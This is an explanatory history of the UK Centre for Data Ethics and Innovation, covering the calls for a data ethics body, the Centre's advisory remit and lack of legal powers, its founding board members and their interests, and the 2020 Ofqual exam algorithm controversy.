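# The Advisory Board of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: Founding, Powers and Members from 2018

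## Why the government decided to create a data ethics body

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a UK government body that advised on the laws, standards and institutions that determine how organisations may use data and artificial intelligence. The government set it up in 2018 under a board of outside experts chaired by Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data firm. *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, a government press release of 20 November 2018, names the eleven members who joined him, including a bishop, a fertility scientist and a former chair of the communications regulator. The board's task was to find where existing rules fell short, describe good practice and tell ministers what to change. It could not make rules or punish anyone for breaking them. A new group, officially called the advisory board, replaced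 it in September 2021, and that group closed on 9 September 2023.

### Data ethics, and who deals with it

Policymakers used "data ethics" to cover uses of data that might well be legal but that people still had reason to object to, along with uses that the law did not yet adequately address. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016) treated it as a matter of balancing privacy, anonymisation (removing whatever identifies a person from a record), security and public benefit. The list of concerns had grown by the time of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), in which ministers asked for views on the new body. Its examples include job applications that software rejects without a clear explanation, automated tools that reproduce inequities in criminal justice, and a small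 number of companies with enough data to influence how people behave.

That department (DCMS) was the Centre's sponsor department, meaning it funded the Centre and answered for it to Parliament. The Centre's chair was accountable to the DCMS Secretary of State for the Centre's performance.

The British government has several kinds of body that can deal with questions like these, and much of the Centre's history depended on which kind it was. A regulator has legal powers over other organisations. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could carry out compulsory audits of central government departments.

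A statutory adviser has no such powers, but an Act of Parliament establishes it and sets its functions, so ministers cannot abolish or change it on their own. In 2017 the Conservatives promised to give the National Data Guardian for Health and Social Care this status. *Data Manifest(o)ations*, a post on the information law blog Panopticon, describes the Guardian as a body that gives guidance and does not regulate.

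An expert committee is a group of outside specialists that advises a department and has no separate legal existence. In its reply to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the government gave the example of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee, which comments on proposals to use data for statistics and research.

### The calls of 2016

People were discussing a national data ethics body before any minister took up the idea. In November 2015 the Royal Statistical Society gathered 28 people from government, universities and business to discuss what a "Council of Data Ethics" might usefully do. The United States already had a Council for Big Data, Ethics and Society, which the National Science Foundation had helped set up, and Britain had no equivalent. The meeting's priorities included seeking a public mandate for the use of data. The Society published *The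 Opportunities and Ethics of Big Data* in February 2016, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport later cited it as one of the calls that led to the Centre.

The MPs reported in the same month and were mostly enthusiastic about big data. They repeated an estimate that it could add £216 billion to the UK economy over five years, and noted that most companies thought they were analysing only 12% of their data. But they worried about trust. The NHS scheme care.data, which was meant to bring patient records together, had lost momentum and been delayed, and the MPs thought public distrust over privacy and security was "often well founded".

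The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), agreed in December 2015, also raised a legal problem. It appeared to let organisations re-use data, and perhaps re-identify the people in it, if they could cite "legitimate interests" or the "public interest". Some of this data was many years old and no longer had a clear record of consent. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee saw arguments on both sides and thought it unsatisfactory for the government to have no position. It asked ministers to clarify how they read the regulation and to establish a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute, a data science research institute. The MPs wanted the council to have "appropriate terms of reference" but did not ask for it to have legal powers.

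In a February 2016 paper based on a talk at the Turing Institute, the British innovation foundation Nesta proposed a stronger public institution, a Machine Intelligence Commission that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology as it developed. Nesta argued that informed trust required such a commission. It cited human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as fields where institutions had earned public trust and industries had then grown, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had impeded progress. In a later account of the design, Nesta gave the commission "some formal powers of investigation and action".

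Nesta later wrote that the government was implementing its proposal by creating the Centre. This overstates how closely the Centre matched the proposal, because the Centre had no powers of investigation. DCMS listed the Nesta paper among the reports that had helped shape its thinking, but did not cite it among the calls for a new body.

In its reply to the MPs, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published on 26 April 2016, the government said it already had internal arrangements for considering data ethics and that the Cabinet Office was drafting an ethical framework for government data science. But it accepted that the UK as a whole needed leadership in the field. Ministers agreed with the proposal for independent oversight and promised to "consider how a Council for Data Science Ethics should be established". They thought the Turing Institute was well placed to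 lead. Robertson (2016), in *UK Government agree to set up Council of Data Ethics*, reported that the government was to set up the council, although ministers had promised only to consider how. Fourteen months later, two of the country's leading academies were still calling for a national body.

### A manifesto pledge and a report from the academies

Before the academies reported, the Conservatives promised on page 79 of their 2017 manifesto to create an expert Data Use and Ethics Commission. The commission would advise regulators and Parliament on how organisations use data and "how best to prevent its abuse", according to the pledge as quoted in *A first look at the Manifestos* by medConfidential, a group that campaigns on medical privacy. The Institute for Government (2017), a think tank, welcomed the pledge as one of the ways the manifestos recognised citizens' rights.

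The Panopticon blog was less impressed. It objected that the commission would overlap substantially with the ICO, whose tasks under article 57 of the GDPR seemed to cover the same ground, and fairly questioned what a second body would add.

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, and the Royal Society, its counterpart for the sciences, gave the best answer three weeks after the election. Their joint report, *Data Management and Use*, found that existing arrangements did much of what was needed but had clear gaps and "too many silos". According to the British Academy's press release for the report, *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017), the academies wanted high-level principles, with the promotion of "human flourishing" above the rest, and an independent body to steward data governance as a whole, including the ICO and the other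 existing bodies, without replacing them. On this view, a new body would be needed even if the ICO did its own job perfectly well, because nobody was responsible for noticing what fell between one regulator and the next.

The British Academy and Royal Society were more exact than anyone else about what such a body would need, and they restated their conditions in their 2018 response to the DCMS consultation. They said the body should be independent of government, industry, academia and civil society. It should be expert across disciplines, closely connected to decision-making, and "durable and visible", with enough time to build lasting confidence. It should also ensure that each function of governance, from anticipating new risks to enforcing rules and providing remedies for harm, was carried out, mostly by others.

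Nearly everyone who made a proposal in these two years worried that distrust would hold back valuable uses of data, but they disagreed about the remedy. The MPs wanted to place the new body inside a research institute, while the academies wanted it entirely separate from government. The Conservatives promised that it would advise regulators and Parliament, but did not mention ministers. Only Nesta asked for powers to investigate. The Centre that DCMS eventually created matched none of these designs. It sat under a ministry, worked mainly for the government, and could only advise.

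On 10 July 2017, Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked what plans the government had for its promised "Data Ethics Commission" (Hansard, 2017). Lord Ashton of Hyde, a DCMS minister, replied that the government was committed to creating a sound ethical framework.

### What the Hall-Pesenti review did and did not recommend

In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti delivered an independent review for the government, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*. Ministers announced the Centre the following month, although the review had not recommended it.

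The UK government's official list, *Recommendations of the review* (2017), has eighteen items on access to data, skills, research and the uptake of AI, and none of them is for an ethics body. The nearest is a recommendation that the ICO and the Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI, which gives an ethical task to two existing organisations. The review also recommended an AI Council, but its purpose was to "help coordinate and grow AI in the UK".

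The review did contribute part of the Centre's intended workload. Hall and Pesenti proposed "data trusts", agreed frameworks for organisations that hold data to share it securely with those that want to build AI. In 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport cited the review for this idea when explaining why the Centre should work on access to data, and listed it among its background reports. The department credited the call for a new body to the Conservative manifesto, the MPs, the Royal Statistical Society and the two academies.

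### From the Budget to the Sector Deal

In the Autumn Budget of 22 November 2017, the Chancellor promised funding for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (page 45). DCMS cited the promise in its consultation without giving a sum. The Industrial Strategy, the government's long-term plan for raising productivity, followed that month. Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, later said he had announced the Centre as part of it.

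The Conservative manifesto had promised a commission to prevent the abuse of data, but the government was now announcing a centre whose name paired ethics with innovation, as part of a plan for economic growth. The draft terms of reference of 2018 still included advice to regulators and reports to Parliament, but the centre would now mainly advise the government. In his foreword to the consultation, Matt Hancock, then the DCMS Secretary of State, justified the centre by arguing that trust in data underpins a strong digital economy. His department added that a visibly ethical approach could set Britain apart from its competitors and attract data businesses. Nesta had also argued that trust would support growth, and had concluded that a body needed powers of inspection to earn that trust. DCMS kept the argument but left out the powers, saying that Britain already had a strong network of regulators.

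The AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement between government and the AI industry, included the Centre in a package worth up to £0.95 billion. Up to £603 million of this was newly allocated, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The money was for research, skills, talent and data sharing across the whole sector, so these figures do not represent the Centre's own budget.

### Three bodies and their jobs

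DCMS presented the Centre as one of three new organisations for AI. The Centre was to give independent advice on how to govern data and AI.

The AI Council was to bring together leading figures from industry and academia, promote the growth of the sector and see that the commitments in the Sector Deal were kept. The UK government's 2018 press release *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office* named Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI company CognitionX, as the Council's chair. In it, Hall welcomed the government's adoption of "one of the key recommendations of my review", which fits the Council rather than the Centre. The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *The AI Council calls for a National AI Strategy*, describes the Council as an independent expert committee. Its role seems to have softened fairly quickly. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* gave its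 purpose as strengthening the conversation between academia, industry and the public sector.

The Office for AI was a joint unit of DCMS and the business department, staffed by civil servants. It served as the Council's secretariat, coordinated AI policy within government and did the practical work of delivering the Sector Deal.

On paper, the Council was responsible for growth, the Office for delivery and the Centre for governance, but the Office and the Centre overlapped on data sharing. DCMS had committed the Centre to developing data-sharing frameworks in its first programme of work, but in November 2018 ministers announced that the Office for AI would explore data trusts with the Open Data Institute. According to the UK government press release that named the board, the Centre's first projects would be on bias in algorithmic decisions and the use of data to shape what people see online.

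## Setting the remit and choosing an adviser without legal powers

Ministers decided what kind of body the Centre would be before they formally consulted on what it should do. In January 2018 Margot James, the minister for digital industries, told MPs that it would start as "an official committee within my Department" and that she aimed to give it a statutory footing over the next two years. She said in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that once bodies like the Centre were independent, every government department would "have to defer to their rulings". The remit DCMS later wrote, however, gave the Centre no power to make rulings.

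### The consultation

The formal consultation opened in June 2018, ran for 12 weeks and closed on 5 September. Its eight questions covered the Centre's role, the organisations it should work with, its activities, themes, first projects, legal status and powers, how it should consult people, and how it should report. DCMS received 104 written responses, according to *Government publishes response to its consultation*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. They came from companies such as Google and Mastercard, and from regulators, charities and campaigners. Six organisations, including the Confederation of British Industry and the consumer group Which?, also held roundtables.

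The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the government's reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), on 20 November, the day ministers announced the board. Most respondents supported the plans, and a small number thought existing law was enough. Ministers made only "limited changes".

### Three functions

DCMS gave the Centre three functions. The first, "analyse and anticipate", meant looking for gaps in the rules and for new technologies that might create more. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had given MPs an example of such a gap in January. The law was clear about using patients' records to treat them, but much less clear about using identifiable records to test a new tool before doctors adopted it, which had been the issue in a case involving the Royal Free hospital and the AI company DeepMind. She suggested that the Centre could look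 into it.

"Agree and articulate best practice" meant working out, with the organisations concerned, what responsible use of data looks like. Roger Taylor, the Centre's chair, gave the example of recruitment software in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). An employer that buys a system for sorting CVs needs some assurance that it is not biased, so the Centre would try to establish what evidence and analysis the people running such systems should produce.

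"Advise on the need for action" meant recommending policy or legal changes to ministers and giving expert support to regulators. For instance, the Centre planned to compare the rules for advertising, media and sponsored media, because many people were uneasy about companies and campaigns targeting them individually online. If it found a gap, it could recommend a new law or a stronger regulator.

The department also proposed six themes: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property. Respondents liked them but warned that they were very broad. The British Academy and Royal Society pointed out that most described problems rather than opportunities.

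### How the terms of reference changed

The consultation included draft terms of reference, and the November response included the final ones. Much of the wording is the same, but the final terms omit or narrow several duties.

| Subject | Draft, June 2018 | Final, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | "Maximise the exceptional benefits" of data and AI | "Help to maximise the benefits" |
| Research, review of existing rules, horizon scanning | Included | Almost unchanged |
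| The public | Consultation and dialogue, in the same line as industry, civil society and regulators | A separate line on engaging citizens and consumers to understand their attitudes |
| Standards and codes of conduct | Coordinate them with industry and other stakeholders | Coordinate them with industry bodies, public service providers and consumers |
| International debate on standards | Respond to it and try to shape it | Unchanged |
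| Ethical principles | Set high-level principles for the use of data and AI | No equivalent |
| Frameworks | Develop legal frameworks for using data and AI | Identify and assess frameworks for sharing data |
| Training and internal governance | Consider measures | Advise on measures |
| Technological approaches to problems | Explore them | Investigate how useful they are |
| Keeping law and guidance up to date | Identify the steps needed | Almost unchanged |
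| Recommendations to government | On supporting safe and ethical innovation | The same, "through policy and legislation" |
| International agreements | No equivalent | Identify opportunities to influence them |
| Support for regulators | Included, with the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority as examples | Included, without examples |
| Balance, economic effects, independence, work with regulators | Included | Almost unchanged |
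| Parliament | Report regularly on whether regulation is adequate | No equivalent |
| Trial phase | No equivalent | Review the functions and assess what legal powers they might need |

The new line on citizens partly met a request from the British Academy and Royal Society to make public dialogue more prominent in the Centre's objectives. But the word "dialogue" was removed, and learning about people's attitudes is a smaller task than holding a conversation with them.

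Ministers did not explain why the Centre would no longer set ethical principles. A few months later, Taylor thought that others had already done a lot of work on principles and that the Centre should find out what they meant in practice. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it left open whose principles the Centre would apply. On 21 November, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the Centre would produce its own ethical framework. Lord Ashton, replying for the government, did not answer this question (Hansard, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018).

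Losing the duty to report to Parliament mattered more. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, responded to the consultation through the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018), a research body it was setting up. The institute thought the draft terms needed only modest changes. It saw regular reporting to Parliament as a "unique opportunity" for the Centre to shape research priorities, and hoped the Centre would work closely with a select committee. Ministers noted "repeated calls" from respondents for reports to Parliament, but then removed the duty from the terms without giving a reason.

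They replaced it with an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament. The Centre would also publish an overall assessment of how the country governed data. MPs could therefore read much of the same material, but the Centre would now formally report to them through the minister who funded it.

### Regulator, statutory adviser or committee

The Centre could have been a regulator, a statutory adviser or a committee with no basis in law.

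Those who wanted regulation argued that advice does not stop anyone from doing anything. In the Commons debate of 20 November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah described a taxi service that charges people more when their phone battery is low and a recruitment service that puts men first for better-paid jobs. She said such cases needed "regulation and enforcement", not an ethical investigation. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the Centre had grown out of amendments his side had proposed to the Data Protection Bill. According to Hansard, their model had been the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the independent regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research.

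The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport answered that any new powers should probably go to the existing regulators. Taylor made the argument more fully, saying that the Financial Conduct Authority is responsible for the financial system whether people or machines run it, so nobody can give the mach
-run part to another body. Denham also wanted a "deliberative" body rather than an "adjudicative" one, because organisations would otherwise face two sets of permissions. She had her own office's remit to protect, but the British Academy and Royal Society had no such stake and reached a similar conclusion, because they thought organisations might be less willing to engage with a body with a regulatory role.

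These are good arguments against a separate AI regulator. They are weaker against a body that could investigate but not punish, because the existing regulators would have kept all their responsibilities. Nesta's 2016 proposal was closer to this kind of body.

A statutory adviser would have had its independence written into law. DCMS called a statutory footing "critical" to the Centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority, and respondents strongly agreed. An Act could also have given the Centre a few specific powers. DCMS suggested a power to request information from businesses, regulators, public bodies and government departments. The British Academy and Royal Society suggested that regulators might have to consult the Centre and take account of its recommendations. They had in mind the Digital Economy Act 2017, which requires bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics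 before changing how they collect data.

The Information Commissioner was more cautious. She accepted in *The Information Commissioner's response* (ICO, 2018) that the Centre might need a statutory footing, but worried that a power to request information could conflict with her own powers and affect her investigations. She wanted ministers to add powers only after seeing the Centre at work and holding a formal consultation.

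A committee could start work without waiting for an Act, and ministers could test its functions before fixing them in law. Lord Ashton contrasted AI with fertility science, where he said much of the thinking had come before the practice. AI was already in use, so the government wanted "to get things going". This urgency justified starting before legislation, but it did not remove the need for legislation, and ministers did not claim that it did. James told the Commons that the Centre would become "totally independent of the Government in due course", and that it could become a world-leading authority only on this basis.

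The promise of a statutory footing became vaguer during 2018. In January James spoke of two years. In June DCMS promised it "as soon as possible", and in November "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", if it could get the necessary approvals and time in Parliament. By February 2019 Taylor hoped to address the matter early in 2020, but would not commit himself. Ministers never set a deadline, and in 2021 they abandoned the plan.

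Parliamentary time was a constraint, but the Data Protection Bill was already before Parliament, and the Labour MP Darren Jones had tried to use it to put the Centre on a statutory footing. He had also argued for placing the Centre in the Cabinet Office, where it could have overseen all departments. Lord Stevenson said that his side's amendments fell outside the scope of the bill.

### A committee inside the department

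The interim Centre was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. It therefore had to be in London, although some respondents wanted it nearer to centres of expertise elsewhere. The chair had to agree a work programme with the Secretary of State every year, and the government had chosen the first two projects before the board met.

Lord Stevenson asked how independent a departmental committee could be in practice. Lord Ashton replied that the Secretary of State would agree the work plan, but that what the Centre then said "will not be up to him". The government's say in the work plan still mattered, because the Centre was supposed to notice problems others had missed, and choosing what to examine was a large part of that job.

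Taylor told MPs that a statutory footing would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently without one. But he also said that in the meantime its independence rested on "the behaviour of the individuals" and their willingness to agree only to sensible work. He was probably right that a confident board could speak its mind without an Act, but an Act would have provided protection against a minister who wanted to replace the board or close the Centre.

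The Centre's lack of powers was a more immediate problem. Jones asked what it could do if it wanted to examine the Department for Work and Pensions and the department refused. Taylor said it had no power to require cooperation and could only say publicly what had happened. Jones then described an ethics review of a police force's predictive software in which the reviewers received heavily redacted documents, because the suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive.

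In response, Taylor proposed working with regulators that could demand information, such as the ICO. He said that organisations had been cooperative so far, though it was "early days". The ICO's experience suggests that some organisations will not cooperate voluntarily. Denham had told the Science and Technology Committee that she had to serve a legal notice on the political party UKIP to get information for her inquiry into political campaigns, and that the dispute had gone to a tribunal.

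It was not entirely clear whom the Centre answered to. When the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner asked whether it would be accountable to the government or to Parliament, James answered only another part of his question. Lord Ashton said the next day that it would be accountable to the Secretary of State. Taylor then told MPs that the long-term answer was still undecided and that the government would return to the question when it considered legislation. A 2021 statement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, said that Parliament could scrutinise the Centre in the same way as any other departmental activity.

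### Promises in place of powers

Since the Centre could not compel anyone to do anything, its influence depended on whether ministers had to listen. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport made four main commitments:

- The government would reply to substantive recommendations within six months. In June it had proposed to reply once a year.
- The Centre would write an annual report on its activities and recommendations, for the Secretary of State to lay before Parliament.
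- Its reports would be public. The June proposal had been more exact, with publication on the day of delivery unless national security was at stake.
- Board meetings would be open to the public "where possible and practical". In June ministers had asked the Centre only to consider this once it was firmly established.

The six-month limit for replies was the most useful of these, because it meant ministers could not simply ignore a report. Lord Ashton said that it applied to every department. In its strategy, the CDEI described the government as "bound to consider and respond publicly" to its recommendations. But the obligation came from a policy document, not from law, and ministers could meet it by rejecting the recommendations.

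The commitment to open meetings was the weakest. In February 2019 the Conservative MP Vicky Ford asked Taylor whether the public could attend. He spoke of two organised meetings with the public and civil society, and of publishing minutes and agendas, but did not say people could come to the board's ordinary meetings.

### Objections to the plan

Respondents disagreed about pairing ethics with innovation. Some businesses thought the proposals focused too much on ethics. Charities, campaigners and academics thought the two aims might conflict, and doubted that the Centre could challenge bad practice while staying close to industry. The government repeated its earlier argument that the two aims supported each other.

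The ICO accepted this argument, and the British Academy and Royal Society welcomed the double focus but warned that there was "sometimes a tension". The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company that works to build trust in data, commented on the Centre's role, activities and operation in *The ODI responds to the consultation on the Centre for Data Ethics* (Hardinges, 2018). Its chief executive, Jeni Tennison, welcomed the Centre in the UK government press release of 20 November and said people had to be able both to get value from data and to trust how others used and shared it.

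The government gave the Centre little guidance for cases where ethics and innovation conflict. It told the Centre to balance the two, to be "mindful of potential conflicts of interest", and to bring different views together. It also expected the Centre to consider how its advice would affect Britain's attractiveness to investors, but proposed no specific safeguard against industry influence. Lord Ashton described ethics and innovation as "a good tension for the centre to consider", but the philosopher Baroness O'Neill told the Lords that innovation readily drives ethics, and asked for proper rigour in the ethical analysis.

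Others objected that many bodies already worked in this field. The Labour MP Liam Byrne counted 12 other regulators and advisers with some oversight of the internet. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) called the field increasingly crowded. The Academy of Medical Sciences listed the bodies that already controlled access to patient data or regulated medical technology, and asked the Centre not to duplicate their work.

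The Centre's advisory role partly overlapped with the ICO's. The ICO pointed out that it already had a legal duty to advise the government on protecting people's rights over their personal data. It wanted the Centre to concentrate on gaps, such as cases where an organisation uses fully anonymised data, so that data protection law does not strictly apply, but the results still significantly affect people.

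Ministers replied that the Centre had a "unique" role in connecting existing bodies and advising the government on the governance of data and AI. They left the Centre to negotiate its boundaries, and expected it to publish a strategy by spring 2019 with details of any formal agreements. Its boundary with the Ada Lovelace Institute was fairly clear from the start because the institute would take on long-term questions and leave already pressing ones to the Centre.

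Finally, respondents thought the list of activities was ambitious for a new body with a modest budget. The government had allotted £9 million over three years, which Lord Ashton expected to be enough. The sum was more than the £5 million over five years the Nuffield Foundation had committed to the Ada Lovelace Institute, but the Centre's remit covered every sector of the economy. Ministers told the Centre to choose projects by their value, urgency and whether another organisation could do them better, and ruled out large public education campaigns.

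Taylor had £2.5 million for his first 12 months. He told the Science and Technology Committee that, even without new powers, the Centre would need to be larger to cover the issues the public could reasonably expect it to. Under its terms of reference, the Centre was to give regulators expert advice and support, but Taylor warned that a regulator with an AI problem could not expect it to send out "a hit team", at least in the first year.

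## Appointing the chair and the members

The Centre had no legal powers, so it depended heavily on who sat on its board. DCMS chose the chair first. On 13 June 2018, the day the consultation opened, ministers confirmed that Roger Taylor would lead the Centre. In a press release that day, *Huge boost to UK's data capability*, the department also promised to publish a call for people interested in joining the board.

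DCMS held an open competition for members over the summer. Jeremy Wright, who had by then replaced Matt Hancock as Secretary of State, chose eleven people and announced them on 20 November 2018. Their two-year terms began on 26 November. In the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed*, ministers called the competition "fair and open" but did not say how many people applied or who assessed them.

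Candidates applied while the government was still consulting on what the Centre should do and what legal status it should have. This saved several months compared with settling the remit first, and it did candidates little harm because the final plans changed only slightly. However, respondents' views probably came too late to affect the job description. One minister also chose the advisers and agreed their work programme, although the British Academy and Royal Society had wanted the new body to be independent of government.

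The board's original two-year terms were short for a new organisation. They ran out just as the Centre published its review of bias in algorithms, one of its first two projects, on 27 November 2020. According to the CDEI minutes for January 2021, the end date had by then moved to May, and DCMS was designing a process to appoint the next board.

Members of the 2021 advisory board received £10,800 a year for up to three days' work a month, according to the CDEI's pay notice. This comes to £300 a day for someone who works all 36 days. The CDEI (2019) first published pay details on 24 October 2019, eleven months after the founding members' terms began, but replaced the text after appointing a deputy chair and again in October 2021. The remaining version does not give the founding members' 2018 rate or the pay of the chair and deputy chair.

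### Roger Taylor

Taylor studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford and took a master's degree in economics at Birkbeck. He worked as a researcher for the Consumers' Association and as a *Financial Times* correspondent in Britain and the United States. According to FE Week's *The interview Roger Taylor*, he covered technology for the newspaper before moving into data businesses.

He then co-founded Dr Foster, which used public data to publish independent ratings of healthcare. It campaigned for patients to have more information and influence in the NHS, according to King's College London's *Roger Taylor*. He also advised the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, on its use of intelligence, and founded a network on open public services at the Royal Society of Arts. He argued that citizens and civil society should have more control over data,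 according to the IIC's *Roger Taylor*, a biography from his time at the Centre.

Taylor's background suited the job. He had run a company that made money from public data, but he had also thought about who should control such data. He was not an AI researcher or a philosopher, but the Centre could find those elsewhere. Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired the Royal Society's joint report with the British Academy on data governance, welcomed his appointment on the Society's behalf (Royal Society, 2018).

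DCMS also cited his experience at Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England. He had sat on its board before becoming its chair in December 2016, and he stayed on as chair when he joined the Centre. His official UK government biography, *Roger Taylor*, dates his appointment at the Centre to July 2018, a month after the announcement.

### The eleven members

The posts below are those in the government's announcement of November 2018.

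| Member | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Edwina Dunn | Chief executive of Starcount; co-founder and former chief executive of dunnhumby | Customer data |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information, Oxford; chair of the Alan Turing Institute's Data Ethics Group | Digital ethics |
| Dame Patricia Hodgson | Former chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator; non-executive member of the Competition Commission | Media and competition regulation |
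| Susan Liautaud | Public policy school, Stanford; vice-chair of the Court of Governors, London School of Economics; founder of the Ethics Incubator | Ethics in organisations |
| Baroness (Kate) Rock | Member of the House of Lords Committee on AI; non-executive director of Keller Group | Politics and business |
| Steven Croft | Bishop of Oxford; member of the House of Lords Committee on AI | Religion and moral thought |
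| Richard Sargeant | Chief commercial officer, ASI Data Science | Commercial data science |
| Kriti Sharma | Vice-president of AI, Sage Group | Business software and AI |
| Dame Glenys Stacey | Chief Inspector of Probation; former chief executive of Ofqual | Public regulation |
| Adrian Weller | Senior fellow in machine learning, Cambridge; programme director for AI, Alan Turing Institute | Machine learning research |
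| Lord (Robert) Winston | Professor of science and society, Imperial College London | Fertility medicine, genetics and public understanding of science |

Stacey's term began later than the others'. The government gave February 2019 as her start date, but the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* for the first meeting, on 10 December 2018, give March. The difference had little practical effect, because she attended the December and January meetings before her term began and was on the steering group for one of the two reviews by the end of January.

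Dunn was a founding member and became deputy chair in November 2020. Ministers had not named a deputy in 2018. Decision Marketing's *Edwina Dunn joins body to advise Govt on data ethics* reported that she had co-founded dunnhumby, the company behind Tesco's Clubcard loyalty scheme, and later sold it to Tesco. The UK government's *Edwina Dunn OBE* also lists a seat on the board of the Geospatial Commission, which set national strategy for location data. As deputy chair, she led the board's contribution to a DCMS project on the Centre's future.

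### The balance of expertise

The Centre's remit required knowledge of data science, ethics, law and economics. The Centre also needed people who understood regulation, because it had to work through other regulators, and people who could explain technical matters to the public.

The board was probably strongest in regulation. Hodgson had chaired Ofcom, Stacey had run Ofqual, and Taylor had experience in health and education. The board also covered data science well. Weller researched machine learning, while Dunn, Sargeant and Sharma knew how companies sold and used data products. Floridi and Liautaud specialised in ethics, and Croft brought a religious view of moral questions. Winston was well known for presenting science on television, and Hodgson pressed the Centre to write simply and clearly for the media.

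The board had much less expertise in law and economics. None of the eleven members held a legal post, although the Centre's job included recommending changes to the law, and one of its proposed themes was liability, or who should pay when an automated system causes harm. No member was appointed mainly as an economist. Taylor had an economics degree and Hodgson knew competition policy, but the Centre was supposed to weigh the economic effects of its advice across every sector. It could buy in specialist research, but outside researchers would not be present when the board settled its recommendations.

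Three members worked for companies that sold software or data services, but none held a post in a consumer, civil liberties or labour organisation. Taylor came closest to a consumer background, with an early job at the Consumers' Association.

This choice was defensible because members served as individuals, and a board of delegates from interest groups might have struggled to agree. The Centre could also consult campaigners without giving them seats. For example, it planned its first public engagement event with the consumer group Which?, and the bias review had three independent advisers.

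One of those advisers wrote about the review in *Reviewing bias is welcome* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2020). The adviser welcomed many of its conclusions but thought it did not go far enough, because its terms of reference were built around "bias", a word people mainly associate with individual prejudice. The adviser saw algorithms' amplification of historic inequalities as the larger problem. A board member from a trade union or a civil liberties group could have raised this objection when the project began, although the government had already chosen the topic.

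In 2021 ministers appointed an executive director of Citizens Advice and a legal academic to the advisory board, so these gaps were not hard to fill.

Several members already knew one another's institutions and the government fairly well. Rock and Croft sat on the same Lords committee, and Floridi and Weller both held roles at the Turing Institute. Taylor sat on an advisory group for the Inspectorate of Probation, which Stacey led when she joined the board. In the June 2018 press release, Floridi had said DCMS "should be commended" for its new Data Ethics Framework, a guide for civil servants who use data. These ties didn't disqualify anyone, and experts in a small field often meet, but a wider search might have found more people used to criticising government from outside.

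### Members' other interests

Meetings usually began with a request for declarations of interest. On 31 January 2019 Rock told the board that she was a senior adviser to Instinctif Partners, a firm the Centre had hired on a minor contract to run a communications workshop. She had played no part in choosing the firm, according to the CDEI minutes.

Some members helped to oversee reviews that could lead to new rules for the kinds of business they ran or worked for. The January minutes list Dunn on the steering group for the review of online targeting, while she was running a company that analysed consumers' data. Sargeant and Sharma were on the steering group for the bias review, and their employers sold data science and AI. Their knowledge of the industry was a good reason to involve them, and the steering groups could not make spending decisions. Members declared no interests at the meetings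 of March, April and June 2019, or at those of January and May 2020, although they discussed the reviews at most of these meetings.

A public register would have let outsiders judge the matter. In June 2019 the Centre's staff told members that they were refreshing the register and would send out forms, but the CDEI (2020) did not publish it until 1 May 2020. By then the founding members had served 17 months of a 24-month term, and the targeting report had been out for about three months. The Centre later replaced the founding members' entries, and the CDEI register of November 2022 covers only people appointed after them. The rules improved in 2021, when the CDEI committed to reviewing the advisory board's register every quarter.

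### The exam results of 2020

Taylor's other job caused the most serious conflict. The pandemic prevented students from sitting exams in 2020, so Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades their teachers had predicted. The algorithm used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students to keep grades in line with earlier years. A strong student at a school with poor past results could therefore receive a much lower grade than their teacher had predicted. On 17 August, after a public outcry, the government dropped the adjusted grades and let students keep the ones their teachers had predicted.

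Critics quickly noticed that the head of Ofqual also chaired the Centre, the government's adviser on algorithmic bias. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* (2020) compared the grading method with the Centre's interim report of July 2019. That report had warned about "biases in underlying datasets", mentioned unfairness linked to socioeconomic background, and said people needed some transparency to trust algorithms. Steerpike made much the same point in *Ofqual boss’s algorithm malfunction*, published in the *Spectator*'s gossip column.

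Byline Times concluded that Ofqual had "unequivocally" broken the Centre's advice. This is too strong, because the interim report gave general warnings and did not set rules for regulators. The Centre had also chosen to study recruitment, finance, policing and local government, so it had not looked closely at education. Its final report, planned for March 2020, was late, and Ofqual designed its algorithm without it. But Taylor, at least, knew the risks that the Centre had already described.

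Taylor answered mainly as chair of Ofqual. At an Education Committee hearing in September, an MP summed up Ofqual's written defence as "Not me, guv". Taylor replied, according to the UK Parliament transcript, that Ofqual accepted its share of responsibility and that he had personally apologised to students and parents.

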